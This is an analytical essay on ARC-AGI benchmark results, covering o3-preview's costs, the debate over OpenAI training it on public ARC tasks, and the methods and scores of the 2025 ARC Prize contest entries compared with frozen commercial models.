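The $5 is what ARC Prize paid, and its announcement doesn't give an accuracy for that money. Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who first tested the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but the average person scored 60.2% on the public set, so $5 may not always buy a correct answer.

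At the same prices, the smaller run cost 268 times as much per task as a Kaggle entry's budget allowed, and the larger run cost 45,600 times as much. Franzen and colleagues tested their retrained model on the same 400 public tasks as o3-preview, which allows a closer comparison. With six samples, o3-preview scored 11 points higher than their model and cost nearly 1,200 times as much per task, if the $80 price applies to both of o3-preview's test sets.

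More compute probably would not have closed that gap for Franzen and colleagues' system as it stood, since a much longer search had barely raised its score. Taking fewer samples would not have brought o3-preview within a contest budget either, because one sample of 55,800 tokens costs about $4.50 at $80 per million tokens, 45 times what a Kaggle entry could spend on a whole task. Nobody has tested the two kinds of system at the same cost, and there may be no cost at which these two systems would both work well.

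The larger semi-private run solved about 12 more tasks than the smaller one and cost $453,320 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra task. Ord calculated that o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per task in the larger run, nearly as many as in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. By comparison, he noted, his ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

Whether this counts as brute force depends partly on the price. Chollet and colleagues had estimated that a program search like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. o3-preview passed 85% for $342,000 at the original price or $456,000 at the current one, which would make it considerably more efficient than the search. At $600 per million tokens, it cost $3.4 million, and the advantage may disappear. Chollet didn't think brute force alone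 explained the scores, because he argued that GPT-4 could not have reached them with any amount of extra computing.

### What cost per task leaves out

ARC Prize had already argued for reporting efficiency when o1 appeared. After the o3 result, it required reported scores to include efficiency, with cost as the first measure. Chollet and colleagues now treat a score as the result of a method at a given budget. On this view, 75.7% and 87.5% are results for the same model at two budgets, and either is incomplete without its cost.

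Cost per task covers only the computing used during the test. The $26.80 for o3-preview leaves out everything OpenAI spent on training, just as Franzen and colleagues' 1.9 cents leaves out their domain training. It also excludes the work of people who prepared training material, such as Hodel's RE-ARC programs. Chollet conjectured that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled.

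Leaving training out of the cost per task is reasonable if many later users share that expense. OpenAI trained o3 for many kinds of work, so charging all of its training to 100 puzzles would make little sense. A contest model that only solves ARC tasks has far fewer uses to spread its training cost over. Cost per task therefore understates the full cost of using a specialised model more than that of a general one, even though the general model's training almost certainly cost much more in total.

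The prices also measure different things. Franzen and colleagues used the rental price of a graphics processor. A price per token also has to cover the provider's other expenses and any profit, and the provider can change it without changing the model. ARC Prize described cost as an initial stand-in for efficiency and expected the industry to find a better measure. Token counts avoid the pricing problem for a single model, but a large model does more computing per token than a small one, so token counts alone are not enough to compare models.

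Even for people, the price of an answer is a poor measure of the resources used to produce it. ARC Prize noted that a person paid $5 for a task uses only a few cents' worth of energy to solve it.

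## The dispute over o3's training on ARC tasks

Critics of o3-preview's 75.7% score objected to its cost and to the model's training on ARC tasks. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 tasks. ARC Prize disclosed this in its written announcement, labeled o3's results "tuned", and said that OpenAI had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without the ARC training, so it didn't know how much of the score depended on that training.

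ARC Prize's April 2025 analysis instead describes the training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could also include evaluation tasks. If the phrase refers to all 800 public tasks, o3-preview would have trained on 600, at least 200 of them from the public evaluation set, and its public scores would mean little. But the December wording is more specific, and OpenAI staff also spoke of the training set, so the April wording is probably imprecise.

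### What OpenAI did with the 300 tasks

"Tuned" suggests that OpenAI gave a finished model extra training for this test, which its staff denied. In *o3 oh my*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collects several of their replies. OpenAI's Rythm Garg said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's general training data and that OpenAI did no further specialised training on the final model. Another employee called "tuned" a strange label because the model was simply o3.

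On this account the 300 tasks still count as domain training, since OpenAI trained on them before the test began. How much practice they gave the model is another matter. At one token per cell, 300 tasks of the largest possible size with three demonstration pairs each come to about 2.2 million tokens, a trivial amount of text for a large language model. But o3 also learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model can attempt the same problem many times. If OpenAI used the ARC tasks that way, and o3 made 1,000 attempts at each one at the length of its test responses, the practice would come to

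$$300 \times 1{,}000 \times 55{,}800 \approx 16.7 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The number of attempts is invented, and OpenAI has not said whether it used the tasks in reinforcement learning. Either amount could be a tiny fraction of o3's training.

The 75% figure may be a small clue that someone at OpenAI handled ARC as a separate collection. Developers often train on part of a collection and hold back the rest, commonly a quarter, to check progress. Garg said that the team wasn't thinking about ARC when it trained o3 and saw it as one of many useful evaluations. Both the separate handling and Garg's account could be true if OpenAI trains on a large number of problem sets.

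### The objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, complained the day after the launch that OpenAI had revealed nothing about o3's training data. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, he called the presentation carefully curated but the ARC result truly impressive.

Marcus became more critical once he learned that o3 had been trained on ARC tasks. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he argued that an ordinary viewer of the launch video would think o3 had taken the test with only the few examples that a person gets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by saying in the video that the company had not targeted the benchmark. OpenAI staff later explained that the only targeting was including part of the public training set. Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, but he objected to the impression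 OpenAI had given.

The launch charts contributed to that impression by setting o3-preview beside earlier OpenAI models that were not publicly known to have had any ARC training. *ARC AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a LessWrong post, argued that such a comparison needs a caveat even if the training was allowed. Its author later withdrew the accusation of cheating. A commenter replied that machine-learning results usually come from different data and a slightly different method, so o3 was not unusual. This describes the field fairly, but it makes the caveat more necessary, because a reader who sees only the scores will attribute the whole difference to the model.

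Marcus also complained that the charts left out other research groups, particularly Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which produced Akyürek and colleagues' work on test-time training. The joint MIT and Cornell system had scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, about midway between o1-preview's 18% and o3-preview's 75.7%. It had been trained on many more ARC-style tasks than OpenAI disclosed for o3. Including it would have made the advance look smaller and given readers an ARC-trained system to compare o3 with.

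Melanie Mitchell raised a broader objection in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She wrote that ARC had attracted her because a solver should need little or no training on the domain. She thought the 2024 Kaggle winners had already departed from this by training on enlarged sets of ARC tasks, retraining on each test task and generating many candidate answers. In a footnote, she asked whether o3 could do as well without its ARC training.

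Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, took a milder view. Marcus quotes him as accepting that people normally train on a training set, but Wolf had hoped that a system approaching general intelligence wouldn't need specific training for each new kind of task.

### Whether the training was legitimate

Chollet replied that OpenAI had adapted the model to ARC using the public training set, and that the set exists for this purpose. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks to raise the score.

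He was right about the rules, and his reply answers the accusation of cheating. It doesn't resolve the problem with the chart's comparison, because two models can both follow the rules when only one has trained on ARC tasks. It also doesn't address the objection from Mitchell, who understood the training tasks mainly as a way for researchers to learn which concepts ARC requires. She argues that a test of learning from a few examples loses some of its meaning once solvers train on hundreds, whether or not the organisers allow it.

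Mowshowitz argued that people who want to do well on such puzzles will also practise, and that 300 tasks and a simple instruction are modest preparation. Marcus thought people need far fewer than hundreds of examples. Both can be right, since someone may understand the puzzles at once and still improve with practice. Neither gave figures for how much practice helps people.

### Whether unseen tasks settle the matter

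OpenAI's Nat McAleese described ARC as a test set with a strong guarantee against contamination. The tasks behind o3's 75.7% score were unpublished. ARC Prize had sent the same semi-private tasks to OpenAI's servers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, but each request contained only the demonstration pairs and the test input, not the correct output. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI kept or used those requests. Memorised answers are therefore a very unlikely explanation for the score.

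Domain training can still help a model with tasks it has never seen, as the 2024 entries' gains on unpublished tasks show. AI researcher Mike Bober-Irizar, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested one way this might happen. He found that language models do much worse on larger ARC grids, while people do not. When he enlarged the grids without changing the puzzles, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 80% fewer tasks. Part of the difficulty for a language model is therefore keeping track of a long string of digits that represents a picture. Practice on 300 tasks could improve that skill even if none of them shared a rule with the test.

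Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize was impressed that o3's short prompt merely told the model to find the common rule connecting the input grids to the output grids. OpenAI's Brandon McKinzie said that he had written a format that looked clean and used it. Clever prompting therefore probably doesn't explain the score. But a model that has already trained on ARC tasks needs less explanation of them, which may be why such a short prompt was enough.

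### Whether the Kaggle teams had done the same

Mowshowitz defended OpenAI by arguing that the previous best systems had trained on much more ARC material than o3. This is true of the contest's retrained models but not of every strong entry. A program search by alijs scored 40% without a language model, and Berman scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no disclosed ARC training.

The defence also conflates two kinds of training. Mowshowitz wrote that earlier leaders had trained on the test set as well as on a larger synthetic one, but from the test tasks they used only the demonstration pairs, not the test outputs, and they trained on the synthetic tasks before the test. Mitchell distinguished the two in her account of the 2024 winners, but the distinction was missing from much of the argument over o3.

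| System | Domain training | Weights during the test | Score | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None disclosed | Frozen | 5% | Semi-private |
| o1-preview | None disclosed | Frozen | 18% | Semi-private |
| Li and colleagues' transduction model | Extensive, on synthetic tasks | Frozen | 18% | Private |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 300 public training tasks | Frozen, as far as outsiders know | 75.7% | Semi-private |
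| The ARChitects | Generated and public evaluation tasks | Updated | 53.5% | Private |

o3-preview shared domain training with the ARChitects' model and frozen weights with o1-preview. So the Kaggle precedent is a good answer to someone who compares o3-preview with the ARChitects and complains about ARC practice. It is no answer to someone who compares o3-preview with o1-preview, and that was the comparison on the launch charts.

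The result from Li and colleagues' model helps OpenAI's case. The model had far more ARC practice than OpenAI disclosed for o3 but scored only 18%, so ARC practice alone evidently doesn't bring an eight-billion-parameter model close to o3-preview's 75.7%. A much larger model might gain more from the same practice, though, so ARC practice could still have contributed considerably to o3-preview's score.

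The OpenAI employee who posts as Roon also defended o3. Chollet had predicted from early tests that o3 might score less than 30% on ARC-AGI-2. A critic mistook this prediction for an actual score of 30% and argued that o3 must owe its whole ARC gain to training. Roon replied that o3 had also improved by a large margin on other reasoning benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, the best score had risen from 2% to 25%. Marcus later objected that OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath data, which weakens that example. Still, a general improvement in reasoning would very likely have raised the ARC score somewhat even without training on the 300 tasks.

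### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published its tests six days later. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| High | No score | No score | Not given |

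At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, o3 would have scored 60%.

At high effort, the model failed to return an answer much more often. It answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it had failed every unanswered task, to 93%, if it had solved them all. The true figure was probably well below 82%, because answers that came back sooner were more often correct and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models also failed at lower effort. On ARC-AGI-2 it answered 15 of 120 tasks, with 6% accuracy. Knoop said that repeated timeouts had used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

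OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this model directly on ARC data. ARC Prize added that the model had probably been exposed to some of the data indirectly, because the tasks are public. The same must be true of GPT-4o and o1-preview, so "no ARC training" can only mean that OpenAI didn't deliberately include the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that OpenAI excluded even the public training set.

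Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, treated the lower scores as a failure to reproduce the December result. He gave o3's medium score as 56% rather than 53%, perhaps because he left out the unanswered tasks, which would raise the score to about 57%. The public could not get 75.7% from the product called o3. But ARC Prize had itself verified the December score, and a lower score from a different model doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

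Marcus also suggested that, if the measures were the same, the released o3 was arguably worse than the MIT system, which had scored 61%. The measures differed, because the 61% came from the public evaluation set and o3's 53% came from the semi-private tasks. The joint MIT and Cornell system got 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. With 100 tasks, the difference between that score and o3's could be chance.

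### Why the drop does not measure the ARC training

It is tempting to subtract 53 from 75.7 and put the missing 22.7 points down to the missing ARC tasks. Several other things changed between the two models, however:

- The released o3 was a different model, and according to The Decoder a smaller one with a different architecture.
- It handled images as well as text, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other product uses.
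- It used less computing during the test. The smaller o3-preview run cost $26.80 per ARC-AGI-1 task at ARC Prize's current price, about ten times what the released o3 cost at medium effort on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, though the two estimates may use different prices per token.
- o3-preview produced six responses per task and probably voted among them, while ARC Prize's ordinary test simply takes the grid that the model returns. A form of voting had added 6 points to Li and colleagues' frozen model on the public tasks.

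The drop is the sum of all these effects:

$$22.7 = \Delta_{\text{ARC data}} + \Delta_{\text{model}} + \Delta_{\text{computing}} + \Delta_{\text{sampling}} + \Delta_{\text{product training}}$$

The 22.7-point total is not enough to determine the five unknown terms. Some may be negative, since the later model could have been better in some respects, and then the ARC data might account for more than 22.7 points. The data might also account for almost none of the total. The low ARC-AGI-2 scores don't help isolate its effect, because ARC Prize designed those tasks to be harder for AI systems and did not include an o3-preview score on them in the December announcement.

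The April result limits the critics' case. A version of o3 without deliberate ARC training scored 53%, compared with 18% for o1-preview, so OpenAI's reasoning models had improved greatly on these puzzles without relying on the 300 tasks being in the training data. It is not known how much of the further rise to 75.7% depended on those tasks.

### The missing test

To isolate the effect of the ARC training, OpenAI would have to train two versions of o3-preview identically except for leaving the 300 tasks out of one, then give both the same test with the same number of samples. Marcus reports that the scientist Adan Becerra called for results from a version without the ARC training, and that Chollet publicly agreed.

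The semi-private set alone would detect only a large effect. If the two versions disagreed on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 4.5 points, and a gap of 8 points could still be chance. Adding the 400 public evaluation tasks would help, provided OpenAI had trained on none of them. At the same rate of disagreement, the standard error on those tasks would be

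$$\frac{\sqrt{80}}{400} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Running one version on both sets with six samples per task would cost about $11,560 at $80 per million tokens. Training a second large model would cost far more. OpenAI might have avoided that if it had added the ARC tasks late and kept a copy of the weights from before. A cheaper substitute would be to train another model on the 300 tasks and test it before and after, but the result might not carry over to o3-preview.

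Mitchell proposed a different test, which would vary individual tasks and present the same concepts outside ARC. She cited a neural network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The network did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. Similar changes to ARC tasks could show whether o3's skill was similarly narrow, but not whether training on the 300 tasks had produced that skill.

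Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize appears to have published a comparison of o3-preview with and without training on the ARC tasks. ARC Prize revised its announcement in December 2025 to update the prices, but kept its statement that it had not yet tested a version that wasn't trained on them. OpenAI never released o3-preview, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison themselves.

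## The 2025 rules and the fine-tuned entries on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize moved its contest to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and retrained models won again, though with much lower scores. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, came first with 24.03% on the private tasks. MindsAI and the ARChitects had each scored more than twice that on ARC-AGI-1 a year earlier. The contest closed on 3 November. Fifteen days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the semi-private tasks with frozen weights.

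### The rule changes

The largest change in 2025 was the new set of tasks. Four contests had already used the same private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and o3-preview had scored above 85% on the semi-private ones. The new tasks combine several rules and tend to have larger grids. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* that ARC Prize also designed them to resist brute-force search.

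ARC Prize also stopped showing teams their private scores during the contest. In 2024, a team could submit repeatedly and keep whatever scored best on the private tasks that decided the prizes, as Barbadillo partly did. To discourage overfitting and data mining, Chollet and colleagues write on the 2025 contest page, the live standings would use the semi-private tasks, and each team would get one private score after the contest closed.

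Teams in 2025 had to publish their code before they received their private score, so they had to decide whether to publish without knowing their final position. MindsAI had led the 2024 contest and then declined to publish. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* comes from Giotto.ai, which is first, with 27.08%, in an undated copy of the live standings from Chollet and colleagues. Giotto.ai isn't among the five prizewinners, and ARC Prize lists no private score for it. The code rule may be the reason, but ARC Prize doesn't discuss the company on its results pages.

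Each entry could use four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for the processors used in 2024, so contestants could train somewhat larger models or keep more of a model at full precision. Entries still had no internet access.

The new scoring makes it possible to compare a team's live score with a result on tasks it could not tune against:

| Team | Live score, semi-private | Final score, private | Drop (points) |
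|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 |

Each set has 120 tasks, so the standard error of NVARC's drop is about 5.6 points, and chance could explain any one of these differences. But all four scores fell. The private tasks may be slightly harder for this kind of system, and teams quote their best live result, which probably includes some luck. The drops are small and don't suggest that any of these teams badly overfitted its system to the live standings.

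### Where the 20 cents per task comes from

ARC Prize gives the cost of the winning entries as $0.20 per task. This is the price of the contest machine, not a measurement of what each entry used. Chollet and colleagues value a full run at about $50, and Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues report that a run had to process 240 tasks, presumably the 120 semi-private and 120 private ones together. That gives

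$$\frac{\$50}{120 + 120} \approx \$0.21$$

Dividing by the private tasks alone would give $0.42, so the published figure is evidently based on both sets. That figure is the same for every entry, whether the program used all 12 hours or finished early. Each entry is allowed 48 processor-hours for 240 tasks, or 12 minutes on one L4 per task.

The contest page describes the 2025 hardware as double the computing of 2024, but the budget rose fivefold, from $10 to $50. The doubling is closer to the increase in budget per task, from 10 cents ($10 for 100 tasks) to 21 cents ($50 for 240 tasks).

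The page also sets an efficiency limit of about $2.50 per task for the Grand Prize. That is twelve times the 20 cents per task that a contest run costs, so the limit could never have excluded an entry that ran on the contest machine. ARC Prize may have meant it as a general goal for efficient solutions, but the page doesn't say so. The 20-cent figure is the right one for the 2025 entries because it follows from the machine they ran on.

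### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, the two members of NVARC, put much of their effort into domain training. The description published with their code (NVARC, 2025) lists three main components: a pipeline for making synthetic puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved version of TRM (Tiny Recursive Model), one of the two small networks that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tested.

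NVIDIA said in its announcement of the win that long chains of thought and tool use would not fit within the contest's time limit, so the team did the slow reasoning beforehand, while making the training data. Its pipeline broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new puzzles in stages, using progressively stronger models with downloadable weights. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 266,000 puzzles made by mixing concepts, of which about 103,000 passed a check against formal specifications. The check matters because a puzzle whose output grids don't follow its rule would teach the model something false.

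The ARChitects tried synthetic puzzles in the same year and gave up on them. They trained a model to draw screens resembling old video games, then tried to build puzzles from those screens. Only one in 50 to 100 results seemed new and interesting enough to keep, and a partly hand-picked set of 150 added too little to justify continuing. The 2024 results with synthetic puzzles had also been mixed. NVARC's win suggests that synthetic puzzles can help when there are enough of them and a program checks them, but the win alone doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the other components.

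### The 4B model and the recursive network

NVARC's main model is Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba with four billion weights, half as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. The team cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, including the ten colours, a line break and a few markers. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which reuses the model, the domain training updated all the weights on 3.26 million samples. These came from 104,539 puzzles, an average of about 31 augmented versions per puzzle.

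During the test, the program trained the model on each task's demonstration pairs, as the ARChitects' system had. Judging by the name of NVARC's submission notebook, this stage used LoRA. The program then gave the model 16 versions of each test input, using the eight rotations and reflections with two colour arrangements each.

In the later paper's runs on L4 processors, test-time training took 193 to 870 seconds per task, and the whole procedure took 517 to 1,371 seconds. The contest allowed an average of 720 seconds per task, so a program had to finish easy tasks early to have time for the long ones. Even the quickest task in those runs took most of the 720 seconds. The later paper's settings may differ from NVARC's, but these times suggest that the contest left little time for a larger model or longer training.

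The recursive network, TRM, supplied further candidate answers. It has less than 1/500 as many weights as Qwen3-4B. The original version scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so TRM is unlikely to account for most of NVARC's 24%, but it could have helped with tasks that the language model missed.

NVIDIA credits synthetic data, test-time training and "disciplined engineering" for the result, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the top scores in both 2024 and 2025. That may be true in the sense that NVARC's model would have done much worse without it, but the second- and third-placed teams also used test-time training, so its use alone doesn't explain NVARC's lead.

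### The ARChitects' masked-diffusion model

The ARChitects spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 system. In the ARChitects (2025), the team's own account, they list these changes:

- They started from a better model, trained for longer and on more data. It had scored 56.5% in a late 2024 submission that didn't count.
- They trained separate LoRA matrices for each task. In the 2024 contest they had trained on several tasks at once, a choice that Akyürek and colleagues had found to be worse.
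- Their search now guessed the next 16 to 32 tokens at a time and had the model check the guess, which made it 4.7 times faster. They used the saved time to lower the probability threshold from 17% to 7% and so keep more candidates.
- They made the scoring of candidates 5.8 times faster and increased the number of versions used for it from 8 to 32.

The improved system scored 16.94% on the live leaderboard in August. It still could not change a cell after writing it, a serious handicap in tasks where the solver must try several arrangements before one fits. Rotating the task doesn't fully compensate.

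For their final entry, they switched to LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion language model with eight billion weights. The training program hides a random selection of cells in the output grids, and the model predicts them from everything still visible, in any direction. At test time, the whole output grid starts out hidden. The model fills in every cell, and the program can then hide some of them again and have the model predict them anew to improve the answer.

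The ARChitects also changed the model to represent each cell's position in two dimensions, including diagonal directions. Ordinary language models number tokens in a single line, so two cells that touch vertically may be 30 places apart.

### Feeding uncertain answers back into the model

The addition that the team considers most effective was a way of letting the model revise its own guesses. Normally the program turns each prediction into a definite colour before the next pass. The ARChitects skipped this step. Inside the model, every token is a vector, or list of numbers, and vectors can be mixed. Let $e_c$ be the vector for colour $c$, $e_{\text{mask}}$ the vector for a hidden cell, and $w_i(c)$ the weight that the last prediction gave to colour $c$ in cell $i$. The next input for that cell is then

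$$v_i = e_{\text{mask}} + \sum_c w_i(c)\, e_c$$

A cell that is probably red but possibly blue enters the next pass as a mixture of the two colors, mostly red. During training, the mask vector appeared only where the model had to predict something. When the program adds it to every cell, the model seems to treat the whole grid as a draft to improve.

The program made 102 passes per task, in two rounds of 51, with a fresh start before the second round. Each pass used a new rotation or recolouring of the task. On difficult tasks the model often alternated between a few grids. The program counted how often each grid came up and submitted the two most frequent. This count replaced the product rule that the team had used to choose answers in 2024.

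A masked model needs to know how many cells to fill, so the team trained a second copy to predict the size of the output grid. On public evaluation tasks, the size was right about 85% of the time. With the correct size supplied, the main model solved about 30.5%. Multiplying the two gives an expected score of

$$0.305 \times 0.85 \approx 0.26$$

The best live score was 21.67%. The team suspects it overfitted its methods to the public evaluation tasks. This is plausible, but with 120 tasks the standard error is about 4 points, so a shortfall of this size could also be due to chance. The private score of 16.53% makes overfitting somewhat more likely.

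It is hard to tell how much of the result came from test-time training, because the team's account gives no score with it switched off. The program trained on each task for 128 steps, with one augmented exercise per step. Both the August system and the final one used this training, so the rise from 16.94% to 21.67% on the live leaderboard must have come from something else, such as the new model and the repeated passes. The rise amounts to fewer than six tasks and may be partly luck.

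The team found the method of mixing in the mask vector only five days before the deadline. They had therefore not trained the model on its own uncertain outputs, and much of their remaining work went into keeping the repeated passes stable. A model trained for this method might do considerably better.

### MindsAI's pipeline

MindsAI, now working with Tufa Labs, kept the two main parts of its 2024 approach, test-time training and voting over augmented versions of a task. Chollet and colleagues report that for 2025 it added new pretraining techniques and tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the program splits text into tokens. The model therefore receives the same grid in several tokenized forms, which works like a further kind of augmentation because the puzzle itself stays the same.

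The entry scored 12.64% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 55.5% for the team's 2024 system on ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects' scores fell by a similar proportion, so the drop reflects the change in tasks more than the team's work.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes MindsAI's model as Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which is very probably a mistake. Even at four bits per weight, a model that size takes up 35 gigabytes, more than one L4 can hold, and retraining it on 240 tasks in 12 hours would be extremely difficult.

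ARC Prize's summary doesn't give MindsAI's 2025 score without test-time training. The team's best evidence for the effect of this training is still its earlier experiment on ARC-AGI-1, in which it tripled one model's score. Cole and Osman regard both the network and the process that adjusts its weights as parts of the solver, so they would consider a frozen version incomplete.

### How much test-time training contributed

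Giotto.ai's experiments give a much clearer answer for a system of this kind. Its model is a LongT5, a type that MindsAI had also used, with about 200 million weights. Its live score of 27.08% was less than one task below NVARC's. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version five times on 177 tasks that people had written for the purpose.

| Version | Correct grid among the candidates | Final score |
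|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| Less varied domain training, without practice at restoring damaged grids | 69.2% | 43.6% |
| Candidates ranked only by how often they occur | 68.2% | 41.7% |
| Grids always read row by row in domain training | 68.3% | 40.0% |
| No rules for rejecting impossible grids | 69.8% | 32.0% |
| No test-time training | 29.9% | 13.6% |

Test-time training accounts for more than 32 of the 46 points, by far the largest effect. The middle column helps explain why. When the team changed how the program ranked or rejected answers, the right grid was still among the candidates for about 69% of tasks. Without test-time training, it was among them for only 30%, and no selection method can recover an answer the model never produced.

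The gain on ARC-AGI-2 itself was probably smaller in points. The complete system scored 46% on the in-house tasks but 27% on the semi-private ones, so the in-house tasks are easier for it. If test-time training multiplied the semi-private score by the same factor of 3.4, the frozen version would have scored about 8%. That is only a guess, although the factor is close to the threefold gains that Cole and Osman, and separately Barbadillo, found on ARC-AGI-1.

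The comparison also gives the frozen version less computing time. On the team's machine, a run took 1.44 hours with test-time training and 0.73 without. A fairer test would let the frozen model use the remaining time to generate more candidates. This would probably close some of the gap, but the frozen model has the right grid among its candidates for 30% of tasks, so it would need to improve a great deal to match the version with test-time training.

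Even so, Giotto.ai's progress during the contest came mostly from domain training. After early versions that scored between 3.75% and 7.08%, the team found that its program had been running on only half of the hidden tasks, and correcting this raised the score to 12.08%. The later steps were:

| Change | Live score |
|---|---|
| All hidden tasks processed | 12.08% |
| Much longer training beforehand | 19.86% |
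| Grids read in two different orders | 25.00% |
| Practice at restoring damaged grids as well as solving tasks | 27.08% |

Each of the last three steps changed the model that test-time training starts from. A team can therefore, without contradiction, credit most of its final score to test-time training and most of its improvement over the year to something else. NVARC's emphasis on synthetic puzzles fits this pattern.

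### Frozen models at the end of 2025

By the time ARC Prize announced the winners on 5 December, several commercial models had outscored them. ARC Prize (2025) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6%. It reports a higher score for Gemini 3 Pro when used inside a program by Poetiq, an AI company.

| System | Weights during the test | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
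|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Updated | Private | 12.64% | $0.20 |
| The ARChitects | Updated | Private | 16.53% | $0.20 |
| NVARC, final score | Updated | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| NVARC, live score | Updated | Semi-private | 27.64% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frozen | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Frozen | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | Frozen | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |

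Poetiq's program adds what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, a cycle of proposing, checking and revising solutions much like those Greenblatt and Berman used in 2024. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points and its cost by a factor of 38, to about $30 per task (ARC Prize gives both $30 and $31). The extra cost comes to about $130 for each additional task solved. Poetiq itself reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

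A loop of this kind needs a capable model. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes a contest attempt by Trelis in which a model wrote programs within Kaggle's limits. It scored 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, or two out of 120. Trelis then retrained a small recursive network and scored 6.67%.

Chollet and colleagues now put test-time training in the same family as these loops, because both use feedback to improve a solution step by step. This is a considerable change from their 2024 report, which treated weight updates as what frozen models lacked. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), Knoop went further and said that loops that revise programs were outperforming test-time training. Poetiq's 54% supports him on accuracy, but its system cost about 150 times as much per task as NVARC's.

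The frozen models may also have been trained on ARC data. When ARC Prize tested a version of Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and no mention of ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC normally uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in its training, and they believe this helps such models to some extent. They can't tell how much it helps or whether Google included the data deliberately. Gemini 3 also made obvious mistakes on dozens of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so familiarity with the format doesn't guarantee a right answer.

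So the table doesn't separate systems with domain training from systems without it. NVARC published its practice puzzles, but nobody outside Google knows how many ARC tasks Gemini 3 was trained on, or in what form.

### Whether the 4B model outperformed larger ones

NVIDIA claims in its announcement that NVARC's 4B model "outperformed far larger, more expensive models on the same benchmark", but doesn't name any of them. Whether the claim holds depends on when the comparison is made.

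When the contest closed on 3 November, NVARC's live score was well ahead of those of the commercial models that ARC Prize had tested on the same tasks earlier in the year. The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort for $2.52 per task, about twelve times NVARC's cost. TBPN Digest describes Gemini 3's result as roughly twice the previous level, which implies that the best ordinary commercial model before it scored about 15%.

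NVIDIA's claim no longer held for the leading models when the company announced it around the time of the awards in December. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 31% and Claude Opus 4.5 37.6%. Neither scored lower than NVARC's system, though both are far more expensive.

The official comparison of 24.03% with 31% uses scores from two different test sets. The live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, as ARC Prize does for commercial models, so NVARC's 27.64% is the better figure to compare with Gemini's score. (NVIDIA's current text gives 24.03% as the public leaderboard score, but an earlier version gives 27.64%, and ARC Prize lists 24.03% as the private score.) On the semi-private set, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 3.4 points, or about four tasks. The standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points if the two systems' successes are independent, so the lead could easily be chance. Claude's lead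 of 10 points is more likely to be real, and Poetiq's lead of 26 points is almost certainly real.

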